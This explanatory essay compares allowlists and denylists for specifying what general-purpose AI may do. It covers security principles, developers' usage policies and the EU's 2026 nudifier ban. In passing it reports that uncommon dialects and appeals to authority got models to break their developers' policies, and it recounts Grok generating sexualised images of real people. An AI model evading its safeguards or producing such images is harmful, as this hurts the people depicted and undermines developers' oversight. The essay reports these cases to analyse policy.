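# Allowlists and denylists for specifying what general-purpose AI may do

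## What is the difference between an allowlist and a denylist?

An allowlist is a list of permitted uses, and a denylist is a list of prohibited ones. An unlisted use is refused under a rule based on an allowlist and permitted under a rule based on a denylist. A guest list at a door is an allowlist, while a casino's list of barred gamblers is a denylist. Computer security specialists have argued over the two for half a century, using names such as whitelist and blacklist, default deny and default permit, and closed and open policy.

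The same choice comes up for general-purpose AI, which includes models and systems that can do a wide range of tasks, many of which their developer never considered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review with input from over 100 experts, covers systems that generate text, images or audio and that firms often adapt to particular fields. The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or an organisation. Most people encounter the developer's rules in an acceptable-use policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes these as legally binding policies that prohibit users from applying a model to specific purposes, so they are mainly denylists. A proposed bounded-operation law would require developers to state limits on what a system does and show that it stays within them. Such a law would also have to adopt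 some kind of list.

### The two lists as sets

Let U be the set of all possible uses of a system. An allowlist is a subset A of U, and its rule permits the uses in A and refuses the rest, U ∖ A. A denylist is a subset D of U, and its rule refuses the uses in D and permits the rest, U ∖ D.

Suppose an office assistant can do exactly five things: summarise an invoice, translate a letter, draft a contract, pay a supplier and delete a record. The office manager wants the paperwork done but no money moved and nothing deleted. The allowlist {summarise, translate, draft} and the denylist {pay, delete} both achieve this. Whenever the set of possible uses U is finite and fully known, any allowlist A can be replaced by the denylist D = U ∖ A, which contains every use not in A. Five uses allow 2⁵ = 32 different rules, and either kind of list can express all of them, so the manager can choose whichever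 list is shorter.

Now the supplier updates the software, and the assistant can send e-mail. The manager has made no decision about e-mail, and neither list mentions it. Under the allowlist the assistant may not send any, but under the denylist it may write to every customer on file.

The uses that a list's author has considered are either permitted (P) or prohibited (D), and all other uses are unlisted (N). An allowlist permits only P, while a denylist permits both P and N. The two rules therefore differ only in their default, which is how they treat N, and if N is empty they are the same rule. For general-purpose AI, N is never empty, and it may well be far larger than P and D combined.

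The textbook treatment of access control, the branch of security that decides who may do what to which data, has the same three-way split. In *Access Control*, Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati define a closed policy as one that allows a request only if some authorisation permits it, and an open policy as one that allows a request unless some authorisation denies it. They report that most systems adopt closed policies, and that open policies have usually been used only where the need for protection is weak. They also consider using both lists at once, which makes exceptions easier to handle. To admit a group of a thousand people except Bob, a purely closed policy needs 999 separate entries, while a mixed one needs only two, one allowing the group and one denying Bob.

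Mixing the two lists creates two problems, because a request may match neither list or both. A default handles requests that match neither. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati think it too heavy a burden to make policy writers rule explicitly on every possible request, even for files and databases, where the requests can at least be counted. For requests that match both lists, they consider several tie-breaking rules (the denial wins, the more specific entry wins, the more recent entry wins) and conclude that none is perfect.

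The entries on a real list are descriptions of tasks, which makes real lists less tidy than sets. How finely a list describes tasks is its grain. An allowlist with the single entry "write text" permits nearly everything a chatbot does and protects about as well as an empty denylist, while one with the single entry "summarise this invoice" permits almost nothing. Someone must also decide whether "summarise this invoice and flag any odd charges" is the listed task or a different one. Deciding where one task ends and another begins is called task individuation, and it has to be done before the set notation can be applied. An entry may also carry a condition. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati give the example of bank clerks who may open accounts' records only from machines inside the bank and during working hours. For AI, a conditional use is one that a rule permits only if, say, a qualified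 person reviews the output.

### What happens when an entry is missing

The standard argument for refusing whatever isn't listed appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which proposed eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Part of their case is that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, so those objects should be inaccessible by default. Designers should have to justify granting access rather than refusing it.

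The other part is how mistakes come to light. An error in an allowlist tends to make the system refuse something it should permit, and the person who wanted it notices quickly. An error in a denylist tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody may notice, because people doing ordinary work don't try improper routes. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

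This pattern holds when a list lacks an entry that belongs on it, but reverses when the list contains an entry that does not belong.

| Mistake | Effect under an allowlist | Effect under a denylist |
|---|---|---|
| The author leaves out an entry that belongs on the list | Refuses a harmless use; the user notices | Permits a harmful use; perhaps nobody notices |
| The author puts in an entry that does not belong | Permits a harmful use; perhaps nobody notices | Refuses a harmless use; the user notices |

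So the 1975 argument favours allowlists only to the extent that omissions are the more common mistake. With general-purpose AI they surely are, because people can't list uses they haven't imagined.

The claim that mistakes are detected quickly applies less well to chatbots. An employee locked out of a file calls the administrator, who fixes the list. A member of the public whose request a chatbot refuses may rephrase it or try a rival's chatbot, and the developer never learns of the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder also did not treat their principles as absolute, saying that they serve best as warnings. Another of their eight principles is that protection should be easy enough for people to apply routinely, and an allowlist that refused half of what people reasonably want would do badly by that standard.

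Thirty years later Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, made the case more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), which ranked "default permit" first and "enumerating badness" second. Early network managers practiced default permit when they blocked three incoming services that they knew to be risky and let everything else through. Each time someone found a hole in a service they had not blocked, they had to decide whether to block it too, ideally before an attacker used the hole. Ranum says default permit can be recognized by this kind of endless race, in which what the defender doesn't know can do damage.

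Ranum argued against enumerating badness, the attempt to list every threat, when a much shorter list of legitimate programs would do. In 2005, a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and between 200 and 700 new threats appeared each month, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs on it. Ranum had applied the same idea to a banking website. The client wanted to divert known attacks away from the site, but Ranum persuaded them to list every correctly formed web address instead and divert all other traffic to a locked-down server. Ranum reported that the site held up well over time.

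The count is not quite fair, because it compares the good programs on one machine with the bad programs in the whole world. Kurt Wismer, commenting on a later essay in the same debate, objected that legitimate programs outnumber malicious ones by orders of magnitude when both are counted worldwide. His blog comment cites unnamed vendors' data, but the logical point holds without the data. An allowlist is short when it serves one person with settled habits, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users would need a longer one.

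Ranum anticipated a version of this, imagining an IT executive who protests that the company's network is too complicated for anyone to know all the programs it depends on. Ranum replies by asking how anyone can be a chief technology officer without knowing what the technology is doing. That is a good reply to a chief technology officer, but it has much less force against the developer of a general-purpose model, who is selling a product precisely because customers will find uses for it that the developer has not.

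*Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (Schneier, 2011), the essay Wismer was commenting on, draws roughly this distinction. Allowlists suit doors and locks, which should admit few people and must work without a guard, while denylists are used in places open to almost everyone. Schneier wrote that computers mostly used denylists because they were so complicated, and their programs so varied, that limiting users to a fixed set of programs made no sense except on constrained machines, such as a computer in a hotel lobby. A general-purpose model is much more like an ordinary computer than a lobby one, though a deployer can still restrict it to a fixed set of uses.

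### How likely must harm be before refusal is better?

Ranum and Schneier disagree partly about facts, and a small calculation shows which ones. Suppose an unlisted use is harmful with probability q. If it turns out harmful, permitting it costs H; if harmless, permitting it brings a benefit B. Refusing brings nothing either way. The expected value of permitting is then

(1 − q)B − qH,

and refusing is better when this falls below zero, which happens when

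q > B / (B + H).

If a harmful use does 50 times as much damage as a harmless one does good (B = 1, H = 50), the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the damage and the good are equal (B = 1, H = 1), it is 50%. With H = 50, permitting a thousand unlisted uses produces a net benefit of 490 if 1% are harmful (990 in benefits minus 500 in damage), but a net loss of 1,550 if 5% are.

The formula explains why sensible people choose opposite defaults. Someone worried about a model helping with a pathogen assumes a very large H, which brings the threshold close to zero, while someone thinking of poems and spreadsheets assumes a small H. Because H varies so much from one area to another, a single default for everything a general-purpose model can do is hard to defend.

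The formula cannot supply q, the share of harmful uses among the uses that nobody has thought of yet, and nobody knows its value. Testing before release is of limited help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that results on such tests do not reliably predict risk in the real world. *Marcus Ranum Highlights from USENIX Class* (2007), a blogger's notes on the slides of a security tutorial, records Ranum's dismissal of a similar formula, "risk = threat × vulnerability × asset value", as wild guesses multiplied together. The same complaint applies to the threshold. It is mainly useful for showing where people disagree, since two people who agree on B and H but want different defaults must be guessing differently about q.

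The formula also treats q as fixed, but people who intend harm look for whatever a denylist has missed, so having the list can raise the harmful share of unlisted requests. It adds B and H together, although often the user gets the benefit and a stranger suffers the damage. It also considers only permission and refusal. Schneier's essay mentions passport control, where officers let some travellers through, arrest a few, and question those in between. If questioning reduces the net benefit by 0.1 per use and never errs, then with B = 1 and H = 50 it beats both permission and refusal for any q between 0.2% and 90%. Real reviewers do err, and 0.1 is an invented figure, but the range is wide enough that simply permitting or refusing all unlisted requests needs some justification.

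### What a list can name, and where it applies

So far, "use" has covered several different things. In practice, a list can name uses, content, actions or people, and it matters which.

Content is the easiest to check because it is directly visible, but the same words can serve opposite purposes. Klyman points out that bans on abusive content generally apply to requests to generate it, and that a model will still classify such text when someone asks. A moderator asking whether a post is abusive and a troll asking for the post to be written are dealing with the same content. A list of uses separates the two, but it depends on purposes that a request may not reveal. Lists of people avoid this problem by ignoring purpose. The "access control list" in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary is an allowlist of this kind, naming the users or other accountable parties who may have access to an object.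 Klyman cites an AI example, Alibaba Cloud's licence for its Qwen-VL model, which restricts firms with over 100 million users. Actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, matter most for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools with limited human oversight.

Where a list applies matters as much as its wording. In a contract it binds the user, and a developer that catches a breach can limit or close the account. When a developer releases a model for download, though, it has few ways to see what people do with their copies. Model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models, state intended and out-of-scope uses, but Klyman notes that they are not enforceable contracts. The EU's AI Act similarly defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider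 is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. This definition does not by itself prohibit other uses, although it resembles an allowlist. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the Act's definitions, also includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the Act's drafters plainly expected people to use systems outside their intended purpose.

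Developers also build their lists into the model. According to Klyman, OpenAI removed some material of the kind that its policy bans from GPT-4's training data and then trained the model to refuse certain requests. A model trained this way tends to refuse requests that resemble the list's entries, rather than checking each request against the list, so it can refuse harmless requests or answer prohibited ones. For this reason, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 mistook harmless prompts for violations. A filter is a separate program that blocks model output it classifies as prohibited. It can make the same kinds of errors, but a developer can replace it without retraining the model.

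Allowlists fit most naturally with tool permissions. *SkillGuard* (2026), a security framework for the add-on "skills" that extend an agent's abilities, adopts Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. It checks permissions each time an agent tries to invoke a skill and denies any operation that nobody has explicitly authorised. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent to the minimum that its current task needs and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. Under its proposed division of work, developers build the checks that run before an agent uses a tool, deployers decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud platforms provide sealed-off environments with restricted access to files and networks.

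This works because the set of tools is small and known, like the office assistant's five functions. If an agent has eight tools, someone can review all eight possible entries in an afternoon. The advantage shrinks when one of the tools is a web browser. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds that fine-grained access rules suit agents with properly defined tools but don't fit some other agents, especially those that operate a computer, a browser or a phone. An allowlist with the entry "click" permits a click that opens a menu as well as one that empties a bank account.

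## What do AI developers' policies list?

Most chatbot users never set tool permissions, so the limits on their use come from the developer's acceptable-use policy. Nearly all of these policies, like Google's "Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy", list what users may not do. The lists vary greatly in length, and some now include many uses that the developer permits only under certain conditions.

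### Thirty policies compared

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024, choosing the developers from an existing catalogue of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. For each developer, Klyman looked for restrictions in the terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, then in any separate document that either of these made binding. After reading every policy line by line and listing each distinct use it prohibited, Klyman checked all 30 policies against the combined list. The result is a grid of 30 developers by 127 categories of prohibited use, with a 1 if a policy names the category in nearly identical words and a 0 otherwise.

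Misinformation and harassment were the most common entries, each in 26 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children came next, with 21 each. Far fewer policies mentioned political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7), surveillance (7) or plagiarism (4). More developers named misinformation than child sexual abuse material, and Klyman infers that some may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Some developers may also have seen no need to name such material, because all 30 policies prohibited illegal content, which already covers it.

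Because of that catch-all, a list's length is a poor guide to its strictness. Anthropic's policy named 69 of the 127 categories, Cohere's and OpenAI's 46 each, Meta's 44 and Writer's 14. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, named only 6. But over 40 of the 127 categories concern content that may be illegal, so Writer's one clause about breaking the law may cover much of what Anthropic listed separately. Length matters more for legal activities. Nine developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, prohibited political content such as campaigning and lobbying. Amazon, Google and Meta did not list it, so in 2024 a lobbyist could draft a letter to a senator with Google's model but not with Anthropic's.

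Developers that release their models for download had slightly longer lists on average than those that don't (24.5 categories compared with 20), although they are the least able to enforce them. Klyman suggests that the difficulty of enforcement may partly explain the longer lists, since there is little downside to adding a prohibition that nobody can enforce. Many of these developers also reuse standard licences that include a long list.

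The differences are awkward for companies that sell other developers' models. Amazon's cloud service distributes models from seven developers, including Amazon, and Anthropic's row in the grid matches each of the other six developers' rows on fewer than 60% of the categories. Amazon would have to enforce several quite different lists on customers who may not know which one applies.

Klyman also gives seven examples of models without an acceptable-use policy, including xAI's Grok-1. Its model card lists question answering, information retrieval, creative writing and coding assistance among its intended uses, which looks like a short allowlist. But the licence doesn't restrict use, so anyone may use Grok-1 for other purposes. Similarly, Microsoft's model card for Phi-2 describes production use without evaluation as out of scope, but the licence doesn't prohibit it.

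### What Anthropic has added and dropped

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had seven headings of prohibited content and seven prohibited business uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, had 68 separate prohibitions under 12 headings. The version in force since 12 November 2026 has 88 under 15 headings. Restrictions on some uses have loosened, however, as the table shows. The policy permits the uses marked "unlisted" as long as they are legal.

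| Use | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on loans, jobs and housing | Prohibited if automated | Conditional | Conditional |
| Campaigning openly for a candidate | Prohibited for businesses | Prohibited | Unlisted |
| Betting on sports | Prohibited | Unlisted | Unlisted |
| Publishing automatically generated news | Unlisted | Conditional | Unlisted |
| Steering a robot among people | Unlisted | Unlisted | Conditional |
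| Sustained, needless cruelty to the model | Unlisted | Unlisted | Prohibited |

Much of the growth from 68 to 88 entries comes from more detailed wording. In 2024 the privacy section had two entries about breaking into computers and networks. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a separate section on the subject, citing the risks of the company's new agent tools, and that section now has eight entries. The newest section covers deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this, in rules scattered across four sections. The 2023 policy also banned fake reviews, although Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) describes that ban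 as new. The entry on planting misleading material for search engines and AI systems to pick up, however, names a practice that the earlier lists did not.

Since 12 November Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the ban is aimed at extreme, deliberate abuse and doesn't cover everyday frustration, criticism or legitimate testing. Before that date, abusing Claude breached no entry about cruelty, because the entries on bullying and harassment protected "individuals" and groups. The abuse became a breach because Anthropic decided to add it to the list. An allowlist with an entry as broad as "hold a conversation" would also have allowed the abuse.

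The entry on politics had the opposite fault: it banned too much. In 2023 Anthropic barred businesses from political campaigning and lobbying. In June 2024 it barred every user from advocating any political "candidate, party, issue or position", which, read literally, covers a letter to a local newspaper in favour of a cycle lane. Anthropic narrowed the ban in September 2025 to uses that deceive, disrupt elections or target voters, after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Complaints should bring such a mistake on a denylist to light, but here that took two years. Rijo found that the specific ban on personalised vote targeting disappeared in November 2026.

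Anthropic's 2023 list of prohibitions also contained a short allowlist. The policy barred "any law enforcement application" but made two exceptions for American police, who could use Claude for back-office work, such as summarising documents and accounting, and for analysing data to find missing persons or for similar purposes that respected people's rights. A police force that wanted Claude to polish a press release had to decide whether that was back-office work. Anthropic rewrote the passage in 2025, saying that the exceptions had sometimes made it hard to understand which uses it permitted and that the substance had not changed. The current policy instead lists what the police may not use Claude for, such as suggesting whom to arrest, and includes a note that legal research is not prohibited. A list of everything that anyone may do with Claude would surely cause more confusion than those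 two exceptions did.

### Uses permitted on conditions

Uses that are allowed only under certain conditions need a third category, because neither "permitted" nor "prohibited" describes them. Anthropic has set such conditions since 2023, when it required any business using Claude to help give consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the advice and to disclose that it used Claude. That version prohibited automated decisions about loans, jobs and housing outright. In June 2024 Anthropic moved these decisions to a list of seven "high-risk use cases" with similar conditions. This was a smaller change than it looks, because a decision that a qualified person has reviewed is no longer fully automated, but it made clear what a bank had to do to comply.

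The seven categories have become 11 "high-risk areas", which Anthropic defines in some detail. The employment area, for example, covers ranking job candidates, changing shifts and evaluating a worker's performance. In every area, a qualified person with the power to change an AI recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. The person it affects must be told that AI helped produce it.

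Six more categories, new in 2026, apply when Claude controls machinery without a human approving each action, for example by steering a vehicle among people or dispensing a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the equipment loses its connection to Claude, it must stop or hold a safe state. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or a separate controller, so that an error by the model cannot override them.

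In the set notation used earlier, a condition divides one use into two. "Rank job applicants, with review" is permitted, and "rank job applicants, without review" is prohibited. A denylist can therefore express a condition by describing tasks in more detail, without changing its default for everything else. But the condition is hard to check. The model receives the same request to rank 40 CVs whether or not a recruiter will read the result, so the developer mostly has to rely on the deployer's promise.

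Some of the boundaries depend on finer details. Claude may explain how a disease works without any condition, but a condition applies when it interprets one person's symptoms to diagnose them. An insurer may pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation without human review, because that decision wholly favours the customer, but a partial payment needs a reviewer. The insurer therefore cannot know whether the condition applies until Claude has answered, so a list of tasks alone could not have stated the rule. The rule is still workable, because a full payment does not harm the customer, whom the rule protects, and the insurer can send every other answer to its staff.

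Anthropic has also removed uses from the conditional list. Since September 2025, the conditions have not applied to dealings between businesses. Rijo notes that in November 2026 Anthropic removed automatically generated content for publication, which had required human review and a disclosure. A publisher may now run an automated news site without either, as long as it does not violate the prohibitions on deception.

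### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (effective 29 October 2025) also consists mainly of prohibitions, but they are less detailed. The section headed "Protect people" lists short phrases, such as "illicit activities, goods, or services". One entry covers the development, procurement and use of all weapons, whereas Anthropic's policy now has six entries on them. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access, even for a use that isn't on the list, when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Users can appeal.

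Two changes in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) come closer to an allowlist. Since 20 November, the policies have incorporated OpenAI's existing approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses. They also require approval for intermediaries, which are services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. An app that builds a model into its own features does not need approval for that reason alone, as EconoTimes explains in *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Intermediaries are refused by default, and the allowlist consists of approved companies, so OpenAI does not have to describe everything that those companies' users might do.

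OpenAI required approval on a larger scale from about 2020 to 2022, in the early years of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It reviewed customers' applications before launch and published guidance on the uses it would approve. This was the main exception to the industry's preference for denylists. OpenAI has also moved from prohibition to approval in at least one area, military use. According to Klyman, it reportedly deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make partnerships with armed forces easier. It replaced the general ban first with a narrower one on weapons and later with a requirement to ask for approval.

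Google and Meta both had denylists when Klyman surveyed them in 2024. Google's prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and both companies restricted legal and financial advice. Meta's list, which was part of the licence for its Llama 2 model, prohibited activities that risk death or injury, including operating "heavy machinery", which it did not define. Klyman points out that a robotics company could plausibly have breached this rule by using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Anthropic's current policy would allow the same use if the company met the conditions on physical actions. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used the Llama 2 licence, so its vague wording applied to them too. In July 2024 Meta relaxed one common restriction by changing its licence to let people train other models on the output of Llama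 3.1.

### Why developers choose denylists

The simplest reason is that prohibited uses are rare and fairly easy to describe. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. These figures imply that about one election conversation in 250 broke the rules, but this estimate is very rough, because 0.002% is only five conversations if the whole sample came from the United States. Anthropic needs five entries to describe what people may not do to democratic processes, whereas a list of permitted uses would have to include following the news, comparing candidates, finding a polling station, writing a school essay on the electoral college, and so on indefinitely.

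The developer also doesn't know its customers very well. Anthropic's policy applies to people using its apps, businesses building on its models, customers of cloud companies that resell the models, and the end users of all those businesses' products. A deployer that makes software for dentists can list what dentists need, but Anthropic would have to list what every trade needs. Anthropic also sells its models for broad use, and its current policy states that it does not categorically prohibit use by any industry.

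Even a denylist can put customers off. Klyman suggests that developers eager for commercial users may avoid having any policy, because a customer's cautious legal department might recommend a rival model with no restrictions. An allowlist would give that department far more to worry about, since it would have to check whether each new product was on the list. Large customers can sometimes negotiate. Anthropic's policy allows contracts that adapt its restrictions for certain government customers, although, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon.

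Liability is another consideration. Klyman argues that acceptable-use policies shift responsibility for risky uses from the developer to the user, and Meta's Llama licences require users to cover any claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model. An allowlist might weaken that protection, because naming a use as permitted comes close to vouching that the model is fit for it. Anthropic avoids such an assurance, warning that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases" even when users meet its conditions.

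These reasons explain why denylists suit developers, but denylists may not suit everyone else. Klyman notes that developers write their policies without input from users or outside partners, and choose the entries largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks.

### From a written entry to a refusal, a filter or a ban

A developer enforces its written list through model refusals, filters and account penalties. None of these covers exactly the requests that the list prohibits.

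Developers commonly train models to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. Klyman found that the risks Meta wanted this method to reduce in Llama 2, such as terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, matched the prohibitions in the model's licence. But developers have less reason to train a model on prohibitions that few other developers share, and less data to do it with, so these prohibitions are more likely to go unenforced. Users can also get round the training. Klyman cites studies in which uncommon dialects and appeals to authority led models to break their developers' policies, and others in which further training removed the safeguards.

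Anthropic states that being blocked by a filter does not by itself indicate a violation, and it lets some security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. A customer cannot tell from the policy alone what Claude will do in practice.

Account penalties depend on people as well as software, because a breach may be visible only across many conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how investigators started from AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a self-described expert community based in Israel. Its website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts behind it, though no filter would have flagged a single request to write a post about sovereignty.

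Anthropic has changed both the grounds for penalties and the penalties themselves. In 2023 it could issue a warning, adjust a user's safety settings or suspend access if it "discovered" a violation. The 2024 version dropped the warning and changed the wording to "learning" of a violation. Under the version now in force, as Rijo points out, Anthropic need only suspect that a user may have broken the rules, and the possible responses range from a warning to termination. A lower standard of proof catches more offenders but also more innocent customers, so the return of milder penalties makes sense. Sood reports that Anthropic enforces the ban on cruelty mainly by having Claude end the conversation, which is a gentler remedy still.

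Outsiders know little about how often developers enforce their policies. In a post from April 2024, Klyman reported that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they did so. Disclosure had improved somewhat by the May 2024 edition of the same transparency index, which covered 14 developers. Ten gave some general details of enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. It seems much more likely that Google had not looked very hard for violations than that nobody had broken its rules. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies but not to enforce them.

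## What does a denylist leave open?

A denylist would leave gaps even if developers caught every breach of it. Some harmful uses are missing because nobody thought to list them. Others are borderline cases, where two people can read the same entry and disagree about whether it applies. Denylists also leave much to the general law, since many prohibit whatever is illegal and permit most of the rest.

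Two disputes from 2026 involved all of these gaps. One was about "nudifiers", AI tools that undress people in photographs, which the EU had left off its list of banned practices. The other was about what the US military may do with Claude.

### A use missing from the EU's list

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a denylist of AI practices that the Act bans outright. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, nudifiers were not on it.

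In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a new image-editing feature on the social network X. Within days, users were producing realistic sexualised pictures of real women and girls, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children between 29 December and 8 January. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that this count includes people in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that it includes both edited photographs of real people and wholly invented images, because the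 researchers did not look at users' prompts. Even if only a tenth of the images showed real people, Grok produced about 27,000 of those a day.

xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users on 9 January, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. The Next Web reports that the later restriction applied only in places where such images are illegal, and that users could still get round it.

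Meanwhile, it was unclear whether the EU's list already covered nudifiers. A Commission official quoted in IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* could say only that an outright ban might fall under the AI Act. More than 50 members of the European Parliament asked for a definite answer. In March, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026), the Commission replied that the Act did not ban such systems, even those that generate child sexual abuse material.

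In May 2024, the EU adopted a directive on violence against women that requires member states to criminalise making and sharing manipulated intimate images. The AI Act is dated one month later, so lawmakers knew about these images but did not ban the tools that make them. According to The Next Web, this was because they did not anticipate how quickly capable image generators would reach the public. That seems plausible, and it means that someone writing a denylist can know about a harm and still leave it off because the tool that will make it common does not exist yet.

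To address omissions, the Act requires the Commission to keep Article 5 under review. But the Commission missed a review deadline in August 2025, four months before Grok's new feature appeared. A timely review might not have helped. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince European Commission* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, thought existing laws were sufficient to ensure a degree of compliance.

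Virkkunen was partly right. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, explain that the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it, and requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of new features. The Commission used that law to investigate X in January. But it does not cover nudifier apps that operate outside such platforms. So the scandal that led to the ban involved a service that EU law already covered, and the gap mattered most for websites that few politicians had heard of.

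### How long the repair took

The Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it. The package did not originally mention nudifiers, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). France and Spain pressed for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the package without one. The Council, which represents the member states, included the ban in its negotiating mandate on 13 March, according to Niestadt's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

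The table counts the days from 29 December 2025, the first day covered by the estimate of 3 million images.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | X restricts the undressing of real people | 16 |
| 13 March | The Council agrees its mandate | 74 |
| 7 May | Council and Parliament reach a political deal | 129 |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the text | 169 |
| 29 June | The Council adopts it | 182 |
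| 2 December | The ban applies | 338 |

The repair therefore took 338 days. Almost half of those, 156 days, came after adoption, mostly to give companies time to comply. There was little opposition to delay it. European Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and "nudifier" app ban* records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions on the whole package. The ban could also be added to a package of amendments that happened to be under way already. A use that causes less outrage, or comes to light when no amendment is under way, would probably stay off the list for longer.

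### What the new entry covers

The simplest entry would have banned any AI system capable of producing intimate images of people without their consent, but that would have covered much ordinary image software. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group, wanted the ban to apply only to systems that lack adequate safeguards. It also argued that open-source developers who take precautions should not be liable when other people bypass those precautions. An entry covering only systems built for the purpose would have been too narrow, because the operator of a nudifier site could relabel it as a photo editor.

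The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from marketing a system whose intended purpose is to generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bars them from marketing a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly does this without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. Similar rules cover child sexual abuse material.

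A website that advertises undressing people in photographs would fail the purpose test. Grok, as it worked in late December, would probably have failed the safeguards test, at least for images explicit enough to count. A teenager who uses such a tool at home on a classmate's photograph would not breach Article 5, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, though national criminal law may still apply.

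The new entry covers sexually explicit activity and realistic depictions of intimate parts, but not partly nude images in which the intimate parts are hidden. After the Council and Parliament had published similar drafts, Seck and Maier pointed out that many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis and would not necessarily fall under the ban. Much of what caused the scandal may therefore remain unlisted. It can also be unclear whether the ban covers a bikini image, since the regulation counts "exposed buttocks" as intimate parts and some bikinis expose them.

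Nobody yet knows exactly which safeguards are adequate. Under the regulation, safeguards should match the state of the art, and the suggested measures include refusal training, filters and abuse detection. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, more than five weeks after the ban took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

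Companies that break the EU's ban on AI nudification face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), citing research commissioned by Green members of the Parliament, reports that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than 6 million from the EU. Their owners had known the date for months, and apparently only one site, governed by Estonian law, had gone, though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

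### "All lawful purposes"

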